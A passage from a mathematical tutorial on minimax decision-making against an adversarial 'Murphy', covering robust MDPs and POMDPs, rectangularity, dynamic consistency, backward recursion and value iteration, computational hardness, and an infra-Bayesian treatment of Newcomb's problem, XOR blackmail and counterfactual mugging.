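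The same holds in the example with two observations, even though the agent only repeats $a$. The loss depends on both observations, so the state has to record the first one. "After a good observation" and "after a bad observation" are therefore different states, and a static adversary in Iyengar's sense could fix a probability of 0.5 in one and 0.2 in the other and still get a loss of 0.65. The loss falls to 0.50 only if Murphy has to use the same probability in both states.

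A dynamic Murphy can always imitate a static one, so a bound on the loss against the dynamic one holds for both. That is a reason to assume a dynamic Murphy when in doubt, although in the guessing game it means preparing for a loss of 0.5 where 0.05 was possible. Sometimes the facts show which kind to assume. Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *IID*, distinguish identical experiments from those that are only indistinguishable. Repeated draws from one urn, with each ball put back, are identical. Draws from a row of urns are only indistinguishable if the observer knows the same few facts about each urn but different people may have filled them. What she learns from the first urn may then not apply to the second.

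### Before or after new information

Murphy can also differ in whether he chooses before or after the agent learns something. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2011) gives an example with two bits, which can be restated with a box. The box contains one ball, which is black with probability 2/3 and red otherwise. A light on the lid is either on or off, and the agent doesn't know how the light relates to the ball. She sees the light, guesses the ball's colour, and loses 1 if she is wrong.

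If she makes a plan before she looks, the best one is to guess black regardless of the light. Its expected loss is 1/3 under every distribution she considers possible. Suppose instead that she looks first, updates each of those distributions by Bayes' rule, and then applies the minimax rule. The light might be on exactly when the ball is red, or exactly when it is black, so once she has seen it, the probability of red could be anything from 0 to 1. This widening is called "dilation". Her best choice is now to guess by tossing a coin, whether the light is on or off, so she can predict before she looks that she will abandon her plan.

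Grünwald and Halpern explain this time inconsistency with two games against a bookie, who plays Murphy. In the first, the bookie chooses a joint distribution for the light and the ball, both players see the light, and then the agent guesses. In the second, both players see the light before the bookie chooses. In both games he chooses before the agent guesses, which is why a coin toss can help the agent.

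| Policy | Bookie chooses before the light | Bookie chooses after the light |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess black | 1/3 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The plan is right for the first game and the coin for the second. On this view, the observer is inconsistent only if she switches games halfway. In the second game, the bookie also sees the light and can make better use of it than she can. She would do better if neither of them saw it, so she would accept a sure loss of up to 1/6 to keep it covered.

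The two policies agree when the set of distributions is rectangular. For a single observation, this means any permitted distribution for the light can be combined with any permitted distribution for the ball when the light is on and any permitted distribution for the ball when it is off. The observer's set is not rectangular. Suppose the light is on half the time, and the bookie makes the ball red with probability 2/3 when it is on. The ball must then be black whenever the light is off, or the overall probability of red would exceed 1/3. The bookie's choice when the light is on restricts his choice when it is off, just as one fixed probability linked the agent's two turns.

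Grünwald and Halpern prove that if the set is rectangular, any policy that is minimax after each possible observation is also minimax beforehand. The converse also requires every distribution in the set to give every observation a positive probability. Otherwise Murphy may do best by preventing some observation altogether, and a plan can then include a poor action for that observation without raising its worst-case loss. In one of their examples, the worst-case loss is 2/3 and occurs when a certain signal never appears. If the signal did appear, one action would give a loss of 1/2 and another 3/5, but plans with either action have the same worst-case loss.

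#### What consistency costs

Any set can be made rectangular by adding the missing combinations. For the box, the enlarged set contains every joint distribution of light and ball. The observer then plans from the start to toss a coin, and she will stick to that plan, but she no longer uses the fact that two balls in three are black.

The general condition for many turns comes from Epstein and Schneider's *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (2002, published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2003). They call preferences dynamically consistent if, whenever the agent will find one plan at least as good as another no matter what it learns next, it also finds that plan at least as good now. They assume that the agent's preferences satisfy Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms at every point in time, along with some milder conditions. The preferences are then dynamically consistent if and only if the agent's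 set of distributions is rectangular and the agent updates each member by Bayes' rule.

They also give an example in which they find consistency hard to defend. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or green, and the agent thinks that between 15 and 45 are blue. She can bet on "red or green" or on "blue or green". Before the result, she will learn whether the ball is green. Her worst-case chances of winning are:

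| Bet | At the start | If told "not green" | If told "green" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red or green | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1 |
| Blue or green | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

At the start she prefers "blue or green", since she knows that 60 balls would win. But "red or green" will look at least as good whatever she learns, so her preferences are not dynamically consistent. The smallest rectangular set that contains her distributions combines the highest chance of "not green" (5/6) with the highest chance of red if the ball is not green (2/3). The probability of red can then be as high as 5/9, which would mean 50 red balls. With this set, her worst-case chance with "blue or green" is only 4/9, and she prefers "red or green" throughout. Her preferences are now consistent, but only because the set allows for other numbers of red balls, when the one thing she knew for certain was that there are 30.

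Epstein and Schneider conclude that consistency can be problematic in settings like this one, but they regard it as natural when people think about uncertainty one step at a time. Their example is a random walk that goes up or down by 1, where the probability of going up lies in some interval at every step. A transition set also describes uncertainty one step at a time, so a law whose states are all visible produces a rectangular set.

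The conflict returns when states are hidden. The box becomes a law if, on the first turn, Murphy picks from all joint distributions that make the ball black with probability 2/3, and the agent then sees the light but not the ball. This is the first of the two games. Worst-case expected loss is assessed for a complete policy from the start, so the minimax policy is to guess black regardless of the light, which guarantees an expected loss of 1/3. The agent has to keep to its plan to get this guarantee. If it updates each distribution separately and plans again after it sees the light, it will toss a coin and have an expected loss of 1/2.

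### Stickiness and order of play

For a long time, work on robust POMDPs left these assumptions implicit. In *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024) found that published algorithms computed optimal policies under different assumptions about when nature chooses. The paper makes these assumptions part of the problem's definition.

Stickiness determines when nature's choice of a probability becomes permanent. With full stickiness, every choice is permanent from the start, and with zero stickiness, none ever is. In the paper's example, a delivery drone may drift because of a dented blade or because of wind. A dented blade makes the probability of drifting unknown but fixed, which calls for full stickiness. Wind keeps changing, which calls for zero stickiness. Some cases fall in between. A town might try several positions for the monitors that detect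 drones in no-fly zones and then leave them in place, so the probability of detection can vary at first but is fixed from then on. Formally, stickiness is a function that determines, for each unknown quantity, whether its current value becomes permanent, given what nature observes and what the agent does.

The order of play determines whether the agent or nature moves first within a turn, and so whether nature sees the agent's latest action before choosing. Simultaneous moves are equivalent to nature moving first, because the agent never observes nature's choice directly.

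Bovy and colleagues prove by example that both assumptions can change the optimal value. They use rewards, so nature tries to keep the value low. In their example about the order of play, nature controls a probability $p$. If the agent moves first, nature responds to one action with $p = 0.1$ and the other with $p = 0.9$, and the agent gets 30 whatever it does. If nature moves first, its best choice is $p = 0.5$, and an agent that tosses a coin gets 150. A guessing game with a prize of 300 would give the same two values if nature couldn't push the chance of a correct guess below 0.1.

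In the stickiness example, the optimal value is $66\tfrac{2}{3}$ with full stickiness and $65\tfrac{1}{2}$ with zero stickiness. This small gap appears even though nature's choices at different states and actions are independent, the condition under which Iyengar found no gap. His argument relied on the agent seeing the state, in which case the agent needs no memory and nature gains nothing by varying its replies. An agent that can't see the state generally has to rely on its memory of earlier observations. Nature can then use those observations too, as Murphy did when he waited for the first observation before picking the second probability.

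## Computing the maximum by working backwards

The worst-case expected loss is a maximum over complete counter-policies, and even short games have a great many of them. If the law is rectangular, meaning that Murphy's choice in one situation leaves all his other choices open, he doesn't have to search through every counter-policy. He can work out his best reply on the last turn, then on the turn before it, and so on back to the first.

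### Murphy against a fixed policy

In a game of $T$ turns, Murphy knows the agent's fixed policy $\pi$, so he can treat the agent's behaviour as another source of chance. He also knows the history $h$ and the state $s$, even when the agent can't see $s$. He therefore faces a fully observed Markov decision process in which his situation is the pair $(h,s)$ and his moves are the distributions in the transition sets. Grand-Clément calls this an adversarial MDP.

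Let $W_t(h,s)$ be the largest expected loss that Murphy can still inflict from turn $t$ onwards. Nothing remains after the last turn, so $W_T = 0$. The earlier values follow from

$$W_t(h,s) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid h)\,\max_{q\in K(s,a)}\,\sum_{s'} q(s')\Big[\ell(h,a,s') + \gamma\,W_{t+1}(h',s')\Big],$$

where $h'$ is the history $h$ followed by the action $a$ and the observation $B(s')$.

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The bracket contains the loss for this turn if the next state is $s'$, plus the discounted worst case from there. The sum over $s'$ averages the bracket over the distribution $q$, and the maximum is Murphy's choice of $q$. The outer sum averages over the agent's actions. It stands outside the maximum because Murphy sees the action before he chooses. At the end, $(1-\gamma)\,W_0$ at the starting state is the worst-case expected loss over the $T$ turns. (For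 a plain total without discounting, set $\gamma = 1$ and leave out the factor $1-\gamma$.)

Each maximum takes the later values as given. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) derives this step from rectangularity, which leaves Murphy's best later replies available whatever he picks now. Raising a later value also never lowers the current one, so he can maximise each later value separately and then make the current choice. If the law tied his choices together, the best replies in two situations might be incompatible, and the recursion would then overstate the loss.

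The hungry bird gives a quick check. Its policy was to step on lever $a$, stay there after seeds, and switch to lever $b$ otherwise. On the second turn Murphy can inflict 0.5 if the bird is still on $a$, and 0.4 if it has moved to $b$. If $p$ is the probability of failure on the first turn, the total is

$$p\,(1 + 0.4) + (1-p)\cdot 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.9\,p .$$

Murphy picks $p = 0.5$ and the total is 0.95, as in the earlier table of four counter-policies.

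#### Long histories and short summaries

The recursion computes a maximum for every combination of history, state and action. With $|A|$ actions and $|O|$ observations there are $(|A|\,|O|)^t$ histories of $t$ turns, so the computation grows exponentially with the horizon. If the agent's policy is deterministic, the observations determine its actions, and only $|O|^t$ histories are possible. A bird that plays for 50 turns still has more than a million billion possible histories.

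Most policies people write down ignore nearly all of this detail. Suppose the bird chooses its lever based only on how often each lever has succeeded and failed. After any two histories with the same four counts, it behaves the same way from then on. The transition sets don't depend on the order of past events either, so Murphy gains nothing by remembering it. The recursion can then run over pairs $(m,s)$, where $m$ is the set of counts. Over 50 turns there are 292,825 possible sets of counts, which a computer can process in moments, and the number grows roughly as the fourth power of the horizon.

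Other summaries of the history also work if each new summary can be computed from the old one, the latest action and the latest observation, and if the loss depends on the history only through the summary.

### When the agent chooses too

So far somebody else has supplied the policy. Suppose now that the agent wants the best one, and that it sees the state. Let $V_n(s)$ be the smallest worst-case expected loss it can achieve from state $s$ with $n$ decisions left. If the loss for a turn depends only on the state, the action and the next state, then $V_0 = 0$ and

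$$V_n(s) = \min_a\;\max_{q\in K(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'} q(s')\Big[\ell(s,a,s') + \gamma\,V_{n-1}(s')\Big].$$

A minimum over actions replaces the average over them, and the history no longer appears. The agent doesn't need to randomise, because Murphy sees the resulting action.

Working backwards, the bird makes one comparison per turn instead of comparing more than two billion five-turn policies. With one turn left, lever $b$ gives a loss of 0.4 and lever $a$ gives a loss of up to 0.5. The current lever doesn't affect later turns, so the comparison is the same every turn and the bird always steps on $b$.

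The standard references are Iyengar's *Robust Dynamic Programming* (2005), the journal version of his report, and a paper Nilim and El Ghaoui published the same year. Iyengar credits Nilim and El Ghaoui with the first transition sets for which the inner maximum is quick to compute, but objects that their 2002 report stated the recursion without proving that any policy achieves the value it gives. His proof also covers policies that remember the whole history, and he shows that they do no better than policies that depend only on the state and the number of turns left.

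#### The tigers, with one and two decisions left

We can turn the tiger example from Gelb's *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* into a small calculation by assigning losses. We keep her interval for doing nothing, a yearly extinction probability between 0.08 and 0.20. The other numbers are illustrative. Managing the population incurs a loss of 0.1 and leaves an extinction risk of 0.05. Each year that ends with the tigers extinct, including the last, incurs a loss of 1, and there is no discounting.

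Extinction is always the worse outcome, so Murphy picks 0.20 whenever the group does nothing. If the tigers die out with two decisions left, the group loses 1 in each of the two years. The worst-case expected losses are:

| Decisions left | Manage | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.1 + 0.05\cdot 1 = 0.15$ | $0.20\cdot 1 = 0.20$ |
| 2 | $0.1 + 0.05\cdot 2 + 0.95\cdot 0.15 = 0.3425$ | $0.20\cdot 2 + 0.80\cdot 0.15 = 0.52$ |

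The 0.15 in the second row is the value of the better action in the first row. The minimax policy is to manage in both years.

A planner who replaced the interval by its midpoint, 0.14, would do nothing in the final year instead of managing, because doing nothing would then have an expected loss of 0.14, slightly less than managing. With two decisions left, the planner would still manage, because an early extinction brings a larger loss. If the midpoint is right, this policy of managing first and then doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.333, which is 0.0095 less than managing twice. If the true probability is 0.20, its expected loss is 0.39, which is 0.0475 more than managing twice.

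### Discounted loss over an unlimited life

An agent that lives forever has no last turn to start from. Discounting solves this problem, because mistakes about the distant future hardly affect the present. Put the factor $1-\gamma$ into the loss and define, for any guess $V$ at the values of the states,

$$(FV)(s) = \min_a\;\max_{q\in K(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'} q(s')\Big[(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s,a,s') + \gamma\,V(s')\Big].$$

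Suppose two guesses $U$ and $V$ differ by at most $d$ in every state. Replacing one guess with the other then changes each bracket, and any average of brackets, by at most $\gamma d$. If several numbers each change by at most $\gamma d$, their maximum and minimum also change by at most $\gamma d$. So $FU$ and $FV$ differ by at most $\gamma d$, which makes $F$ a contraction. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, there is exactly one $V^*$ with $FV^* = V^*$, and applying $F$ repeatedly to any first guess converges to it.

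Suppose that in each state the agent takes an action that attains the minimum in $FV^*$. This policy is stationary, and its worst-case expected loss from $s$ is $V^*(s)$. No policy does better, because whatever the agent does, Murphy can pick the distribution that maximises the expected value of the bracket in $FV^*$. The expected loss up to turn $n$, plus the expected discounted $V^*$ of the state reached, is then at least $V^*(s)$. The second term tends to zero as $n$ grows, so the total expected loss is at least $V^*(s)$.

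*Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* reports a different proof by Appel and Kosoy for finitely many states and actions. The proof starts with any optimal policy and, at some turn, switches to the policy that is optimal for the current state. The switch can't raise the worst-case expected loss, and repeating it leads to a stationary policy.

For the tigers at $\gamma = 0.9$, permanent extinction has value 1. Under management, the value $V$ of the extant state satisfies $V = 0.06 + 0.855\,V$, which gives about 0.41. Doing nothing forever gives about 0.71. The minimax policy is to manage for as long as there are tigers. (A year of management that still ends in extinction costs 1.1, slightly above the usual limit of 1, but this doesn't affect the argument.)

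The simplest algorithm, value iteration, starts with a guess of zero and applies $F$ repeatedly. If the true values lie between 0 and 1, getting the error below 0.01 takes 44 rounds at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 459 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Policy iteration starts with a stationary policy, computes its worst-case expected loss in every state, switches to the actions that look best given those values, and repeats until nothing changes.

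### Murphy's choice on a single turn

Both recursions contain the same inner problem. Once the later values are known, every possible next state has a number $v(s')$, the value of the bracket, and Murphy has to find

$$\max_{q\in K(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'} q(s')\,v(s').$$

The expression is linear in $q$, so if $K(s,a)$ is a polytope, meaning that finitely many linear inequalities define it, maximising the expression is a linear programme that standard software can solve. If the law instead lists the corners of the polytope, Murphy can compute the sum at each corner and take the largest.

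Another common form of law gives a lower and an upper limit for the probability of each next state. Here Murphy can manage with a sort. He gives every next state its minimum probability, ranks the states from the largest $v(s')$ to the smallest, and hands out the remaining probability in that order, filling each state up to its limit before he moves on. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a tiger population may next be stable, declining or extinct:

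| Next state | $v(s')$ | Permitted probability | Murphy's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinct | 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Declining | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Stable | 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 |

The three minimum probabilities add up to 0.6, which leaves Murphy 0.4 to assign. He adds 0.2 to extinction, which brings it to its limit, and the remaining 0.2 to decline. The expected value is 0.53. Murphy can't improve on this, since in any other permitted distribution he could move some probability to a worse state.

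#### Sets from data and from larger models

A law's author may have records instead of limits. Iyengar describes transition sets that contain every distribution close enough to the observed frequencies $\hat q$, where relative entropy measures closeness:

$$D(q\,\|\,\hat q) = \sum_{s'} q(s')\log\frac{q(s')}{\hat q(s')} \le r .$$

The radius $r$ depends on the number of records and on how confident the author wants to be that the true distribution is in the set. Suppose that, in 100 years of records from comparable unmanaged populations, there were 14 extinctions. For 95% confidence, the standard large-sample approximation gives $r \approx 0.019$ and a probability of extinction between about 0.08 and 0.21, close to the interval in the tiger example. (The approximation assumes that the probability was the same throughout the records.)

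These sets have curved boundaries, but the inner problem remains easy. The maximum equals

$$\min_{\beta>0}\;\Big\{\,r\beta + \beta\log\sum_{s'}\hat q(s')\,e^{v(s')/\beta}\Big\},$$

and a search over the single number $\beta$ is enough, however many states there are.

Transition sets also arise from simplifying a model that is too large to solve. *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* describes how to merge several states of an ordinary MDP into one. Suppose a detailed model has two extant states for the tigers, one with well-connected subpopulations and an extinction risk of 0.08, and one with poorly connected subpopulations and a risk of 0.20. The merged state's transition set contains both risks and everything between them. The true risk is in this set whichever detailed state the population is in, so a bound on a policy's loss in the merged model also holds in the detailed model, as long as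 the losses don't depend on connectivity.

#### Why linear programming doesn't extend to the agent

When the transition sets are polytopes, a single linear programme can also evaluate a stationary policy. It finds the smallest values $V(s)$ that are at least as large as the average bracket at every corner of the relevant transition set. Ordinary MDPs have a similar programme for finding the best policy, but it doesn't extend to this problem because a minimax value has to meet the corner conditions for at least one action, and the values that do so don't form a convex set.

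Iyengar concluded that linear programming had no tractable counterpart for the minimax problem. Grand-Clément gives a linear programme, but it needs a separate group of variables for each stationary deterministic policy. With two actions and 100 states there are about $10^{30}$ such policies, and he calls the formulation most likely impractical. Value iteration avoids this difficulty because it never combines the conditions for all the states into one programme.

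### The same calculation as a game

The minimax recursion also appears in the theory of stochastic games, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. In these games, two players move between states, and their actions determine both the payoffs and the probabilities of the next state. If the game is zero-sum, one player's loss is the other's gain. Grand-Clément writes that Satia and Lave noticed the connection in 1973, in the first paper on robust MDPs.

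We can turn a law with visible states into such a game by splitting every turn into two moves. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the game goes to position $(s,a)$, where Murphy moves. *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* classifies this as a single-controller game, because Murphy chooses the distribution over next states and the agent affects that choice only by determining which distributions he can choose from.

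Players in a stochastic game can see each other's past moves, but here the agent never learns which distribution Murphy picked. This difference doesn't matter for discounted losses, because both sides have optimal strategies that don't depend on the past.

Murphy also does no worse if he commits first. Suppose that for every state and action he announces the distribution that maximises the inner sum when $V^*$ supplies the later values. This fixes an ordinary MDP, and by the recursion its optimal value is also $V^*$. In the tiger example, it is the MDP in which neglect always carries a risk of 0.20. A stationary policy that is optimal in the fixed MDP from every state is also a minimax policy under the original law. However, the announced distributions depend on $V^*$, so another environment may be worse for a different policy.

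Results for games carry over in this way. For example, Grand-Clément uses one to show that, if every transition set is finite, a stationary deterministic policy is still optimal when the objective is long-run average loss instead of discounted loss.

If Murphy must choose before he sees the action, the agent may need to randomise, and the best probabilities can be irrational. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, with two states, two actions and a discount rate of 1/2, the agent should take the first action with probability $\sqrt{3}-1$, or about 0.73. Each step of the recursion then requires solving a small game instead of comparing a few maxima. Researchers are still working on faster methods for this case, for instance in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with $s$-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026).

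### Where working backwards fails

Without rectangularity, even Murphy's problem against a fixed policy can be intractable. Grand-Clément's proof, adapted from Joel Goh and co-authors, starts from the problem of deciding whether a round trip can visit each of $n$ towns exactly once when the roads between them are one-way. This problem is NP-hard. No known method solves it quickly for every map, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

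The proof turns the map into a decision problem in which the towns are the states and the agent has only one action. Murphy chooses the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities of arriving in any one town must also add up to 1, so the choices at different towns are linked. The agent starts at home and loses 1 on every turn it begins away from home.

Murphy wants to keep the agent away from home, and the condition means that the average time between visits home is at most $n$ turns. Because of the discounting, he does the most damage with a given average if the time never varies. The largest loss he could hope for is therefore

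$$1 - \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^n},$$

and he achieves it only if he can bring the agent home after exactly $n$ turns every time. That requires a round trip through all the towns. A quick method for computing worst-case expected losses would thus also solve the puzzle.

The agent's problem also gets harder when the law is not rectangular, because an optimal policy may have to depend on the history, as Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013. Grand-Clément (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows that the rectangular models are the only ones in which some recursion works whatever the losses are. These include the models in which Murphy chooses separately for each state but before he sees the action. If another set of distributions happens to be compatible with working backwards, some rectangular set gives every policy the same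 value.

One remedy is to enlarge the law to the smallest rectangular law that contains it and work backwards on the enlarged law. The result is an upper bound on the true worst case. It can be far too high, but it is exact if Murphy chooses afresh each turn after seeing the state and the action.

When some states are hidden from the agent, Murphy still sees everything, so the first recursion still evaluates any policy that relies on a short summary. But the agent can't minimise separately in each state, because it must take the same action in all the states that look alike to it. In an ordinary POMDP, it can replace the state with its belief, the probability of each hidden state given the history. There are infinitely many possible beliefs, and Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning over a limited number of turns is PSPACE-hard, and therefore NP-hard. Every POMDP is also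 a law, so the minimax problem is at least as hard.

To calculate its belief, the agent would need to know Murphy's counter-policy, which responds to the agent's whole policy, including what the agent would have done after other observations. Bovy and colleagues treat the problem as a stochastic game in which each player sees only part of the situation. They prove that, over finitely many turns, such a game has an equilibrium and therefore an optimal value, but their proof doesn't make that value easy to find. The agent can still list some policies with short summaries, evaluate each one by the first recursion, and follow the best on the list.

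## Environments that predict the agent's policy

Some environments react to the agent's policy as well as to its actions. Aryal and colleagues mention that other motorists may learn to anticipate how self-driving cars drive. If they expect a car to brake for anyone who cuts in, they may cut in more often. An ordinary environment can't represent this directly, because its probabilities depend only on the history and the latest action. Murphy knows the whole policy from the start, so he can stand in for the motorists or anyone else who predicts the agent, but the law has to give him an incentive to predict correctly.

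### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box and an opaque one, and can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both (two-boxing). Before the agent chooses, a predictor fills the boxes. In Aryal and colleagues' version, the predictor always puts 1 in the transparent box. It puts 10 in the opaque box if it expects the agent to one-box, and leaves it empty otherwise.

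To turn these rewards into losses, we can subtract them from 11, the largest possible reward:

| | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | reward 10, loss 1 | reward 0, loss 11 |
| Two-box | reward 11, loss 0 | reward 1, loss 10 |

If the predictor is reliable, one-boxers leave with 10 and two-boxers with 1, even though two-boxing is better by 1 in both columns.

Suppose the law lets Murphy make any prediction on an idle first turn. He knows what the agent will do but doesn't have to predict it. He always predicts two-boxing, because that leaves the box empty, which is worse for the agent whichever choice it makes. The worst-case loss is 11 for one-boxing and 10 for two-boxing, so the agent two-boxes. This law is too permissive because it allows a predictor who is wrong about every one-boxer.

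### Making wrong predictions useless to Murphy

Now add a rule: if the agent's action contradicts the prediction, the agent's total loss is zero. The losses become:

| | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two-box | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Murphy wants the loss to be large, so he predicts correctly, and the agent one-boxes. (This assumes a deterministic policy. With a coin hidden from Murphy, the agent could one-box with probability 10/11 and bring its worst case down to 10/11, because some of his predictions would be wrong.)

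*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* generalizes this. Each state contains the observations so far and Murphy's prediction, which is a complete policy. As long as the agent's actions match the predicted policy, the next observation follows the distribution that the original problem gives for that policy. If an action doesn't match, the loss becomes zero. After each round, Murphy makes a new prediction for the next.

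The recipe also works when the loss depends on more than the prediction. In XOR blackmail, a house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost its owner \$1 million. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict whether the owner would pay him \$1,000 on receiving a letter. He sends the letter if and only if there are no termites and the owner would pay, or there are termites and the owner wouldn't. An owner who would pay gets the letter 99% of the time, and paying does nothing about the termites. If a loss of \$1 million counts as 1, the expected loss is 0.01099 for an owner who pays and 0.01 for one who refuses.

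Murphy could wrongly predict that a refuser will pay. The letter then arrives whenever there are no termites, and her refusal contradicts the prediction. That leaves only the 1% of cases with termites and no letter, so the refuser's expected loss is again 0.01. Murphy therefore gains nothing by predicting wrongly, and refusing is the minimax policy.

In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin. On heads, he asks the agent for \$100. On tails, he gives the agent \$10,000 if he predicts that it would have paid on heads. On a loss scale where winning \$10,000 is 0 and losing \$100 is 1, no change in money is about 0.99. An agent that pays has an expected loss of 0.5, and one that refuses has an expected loss of 0.99. If Murphy falsely predicts that a paying agent will refuse, its loss is 0.99 on tails and 0 on heads, or 0.495 on average. This is slightly less than 0.5, so the rule that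 gives zero loss on heads barely deters Murphy from making the false prediction.

These problems matter to philosophers because the two best-known decision theories each get some of them wrong. Causal decision theory considers only what an action causes, while evidential decision theory also considers what the action indicates about the world.

| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Minimax with the rule |
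|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two-box | One-box | One-box |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

In all three, the last column is also the policy with the smallest expected loss when the predictor is right.

### From Nirvana to missing probability

Kosoy and Appel's original sequence used rewards, and a wrong prediction sent the agent to "Nirvana", a special observation that ended the history and counted as infinite reward. Murphy, who minimises reward in that version, avoided any choice that carried any chance of Nirvana. The agent couldn't simply pursue the infinite reward, because Kosoy and Appel required every hypothesis to leave Murphy a way to avoid Nirvana whatever the agent did. They also considered a milder Nirvana that gave the maximum reward of 1 on every later turn. This made the mathematics cleaner but deterred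 Murphy less, since he might accept a mistake that would be exposed only rarely or in the distant future.

Some readers found this contrived. They asked why the modeller would add an outcome with infinite reward just so that Murphy will ignore it, when the modeller could delete the outcome instead. They also objected that if one-boxing follows only because the modeller has ruled out wrong predictions, the theory seems to assume its conclusion.

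The later formulation deletes the outcome in which an action contradicts the prediction. *Formalizing Newcombian problems* replaces probability distributions with "contributions", whose probabilities may add up to less than 1. The expected loss is still the sum of each loss times its probability, so missing probability adds nothing to it. After an action that contradicts the prediction, the transition set contains only the contribution that gives every state probability zero, so events stop there. The post interprets the missing probability as the probability of a logical contradiction. Losses from earlier turns vanish too, because the total loss belongs to a complete history, and this history has probability zero. In XOR blackmail, Murphy's false prediction about the refuser leaves a contribution with a total probability of 0.01.

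The theory has another use for such objects, which supports Kosoy and Appel's claim that the device arises naturally. In the earlier example of the light and the ball, which is black with probability 2/3, the observer updated each distribution by Bayes' rule and dropped her plan to guess black. The infra-Bayesian update, which Aryal and colleagues implement, prevents this. For each distribution, it keeps the probabilities of the branch she is in without scaling them up to 1, and it adds the expected loss from the other branches as a constant. (A rescaling of the whole set follows, which doesn't affect her choice.) If the light is on, guessing black then has the value

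$$P(\text{on, red}) + P(\text{off, red}) = \tfrac13$$

under every distribution, while tossing a coin could cost up to 2/3. She keeps to her plan. Probabilities that add up to less than 1 are therefore already part of how the agent learns from observations.

The complaint that the theory's conclusion is built into its assumptions is partly right, because somebody has to specify that the predictor is accurate, and one-boxing then follows from a short calculation. But any statement of Newcomb's problem includes that assumption. Kosoy answers that the interesting agents don't know in advance which problem they face. Such an agent can consider the law with the predictor alongside laws in which the boxes are unrelated to its choice. If it achieves low regret against the first law when the problem repeats, it must come to one-box. Standard learning methods give no such guarantee across problems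 of this kind. Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Bell and co-authors that agents which learn the values of actions can converge only to "ratifiable" policies, meaning policies that still look best once the environment has responded to them. The optimal policy may not be ratifiable.

### Predictions that nobody tests

The rule punishes Murphy only if the agent gets a chance to contradict him. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor, Omega, puts 10 in the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent will one-box *on seeing that box full*. A policy now needs an action for each sight. With the same losses as before:

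| If empty | If full | Loss if Omega is right | Worst case under the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | 1 | 11 |
| Two-box | One-box | 1 | 10 |
| One-box | Two-box | 11 | 11 |
| Two-box | Two-box | 10 | 10 |

The agent in the second row would one-box if it saw a full box. Murphy predicts that it would two-box, so he leaves the box empty. The agent sees the empty box and takes both, as he predicted for that case. Because it never sees a full box, it can never prove his other prediction wrong. Under the law, the second and fourth policies are equally good, although a correct Omega would give one a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 10.

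The result changes if Omega instead leaves the box empty if and only if it predicts two-boxing *on seeing it empty*. A false prediction of two-boxing then puts the agent in front of an empty box, where it can refute the prediction by one-boxing. The minimax policy is to one-box if the box is empty and two-box if it is full. Murphy can't make this agent lose anything, and a correct Omega gives it the full 11. So the method can handle cases where the agent must accept a worse outcome in a bad situation to prevent that situation. It fails when the agent must accept a worse outcome in a good situation to bring that situation about, because a false prediction keeps the agent from reaching the situation where it could refute the prediction.

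The condition that separates these cases is called pseudocausality. Let $\nu_\pi$ be the distribution over outcomes when the agent follows $\pi$ and Omega predicts it correctly, and let $C_{\pi^*}$ be the set of outcomes in which every action agrees with $\pi^*$. A problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy $\pi^*$ such that, for every policy $\pi$,

$$\operatorname{supp}(\nu_\pi)\subseteq C_{\pi^*}\;\Rightarrow\;\pi \text{ is also optimal},$$

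where $\operatorname{supp}(\nu_\pi)$ is the set of outcomes that have positive probability under $\nu_\pi$. In other words, no bad policy may differ from $\pi^*$ only in situations that never arise under the bad policy. If one did, Murphy could treat a follower of $\pi^*$ as a follower of the bad policy, and nothing would ever contradict him. The transparent problem fails the test because always two-boxing differs from the policy in the second row only when the box is full, and a correct Omega never shows a full box to an agent that always two-boxes. The first row fails in the same way against the third.

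A little noise restores the condition. Suppose Omega fills the box with probability $\varepsilon$ even when it expects the agent to two-box on seeing it full. *Formalizing Newcombian problems* uses amounts of \$1,000 and \$1 million, and a loss scale from 0 for getting both to 1 for getting nothing. In a single round, Murphy can still predict two-boxing at a full box and inflict a loss of $0.999(1-\varepsilon)$ on both policies that two-box when the box is empty. Over many rounds, an agent that would one-box at a full box will eventually see one and prove the prediction wrong, which reduces the loss from every round to zero. If Murphy predicts two-boxing in all $n$ rounds, this agent's average loss is only $0.999(1-\varepsilon)^n$.

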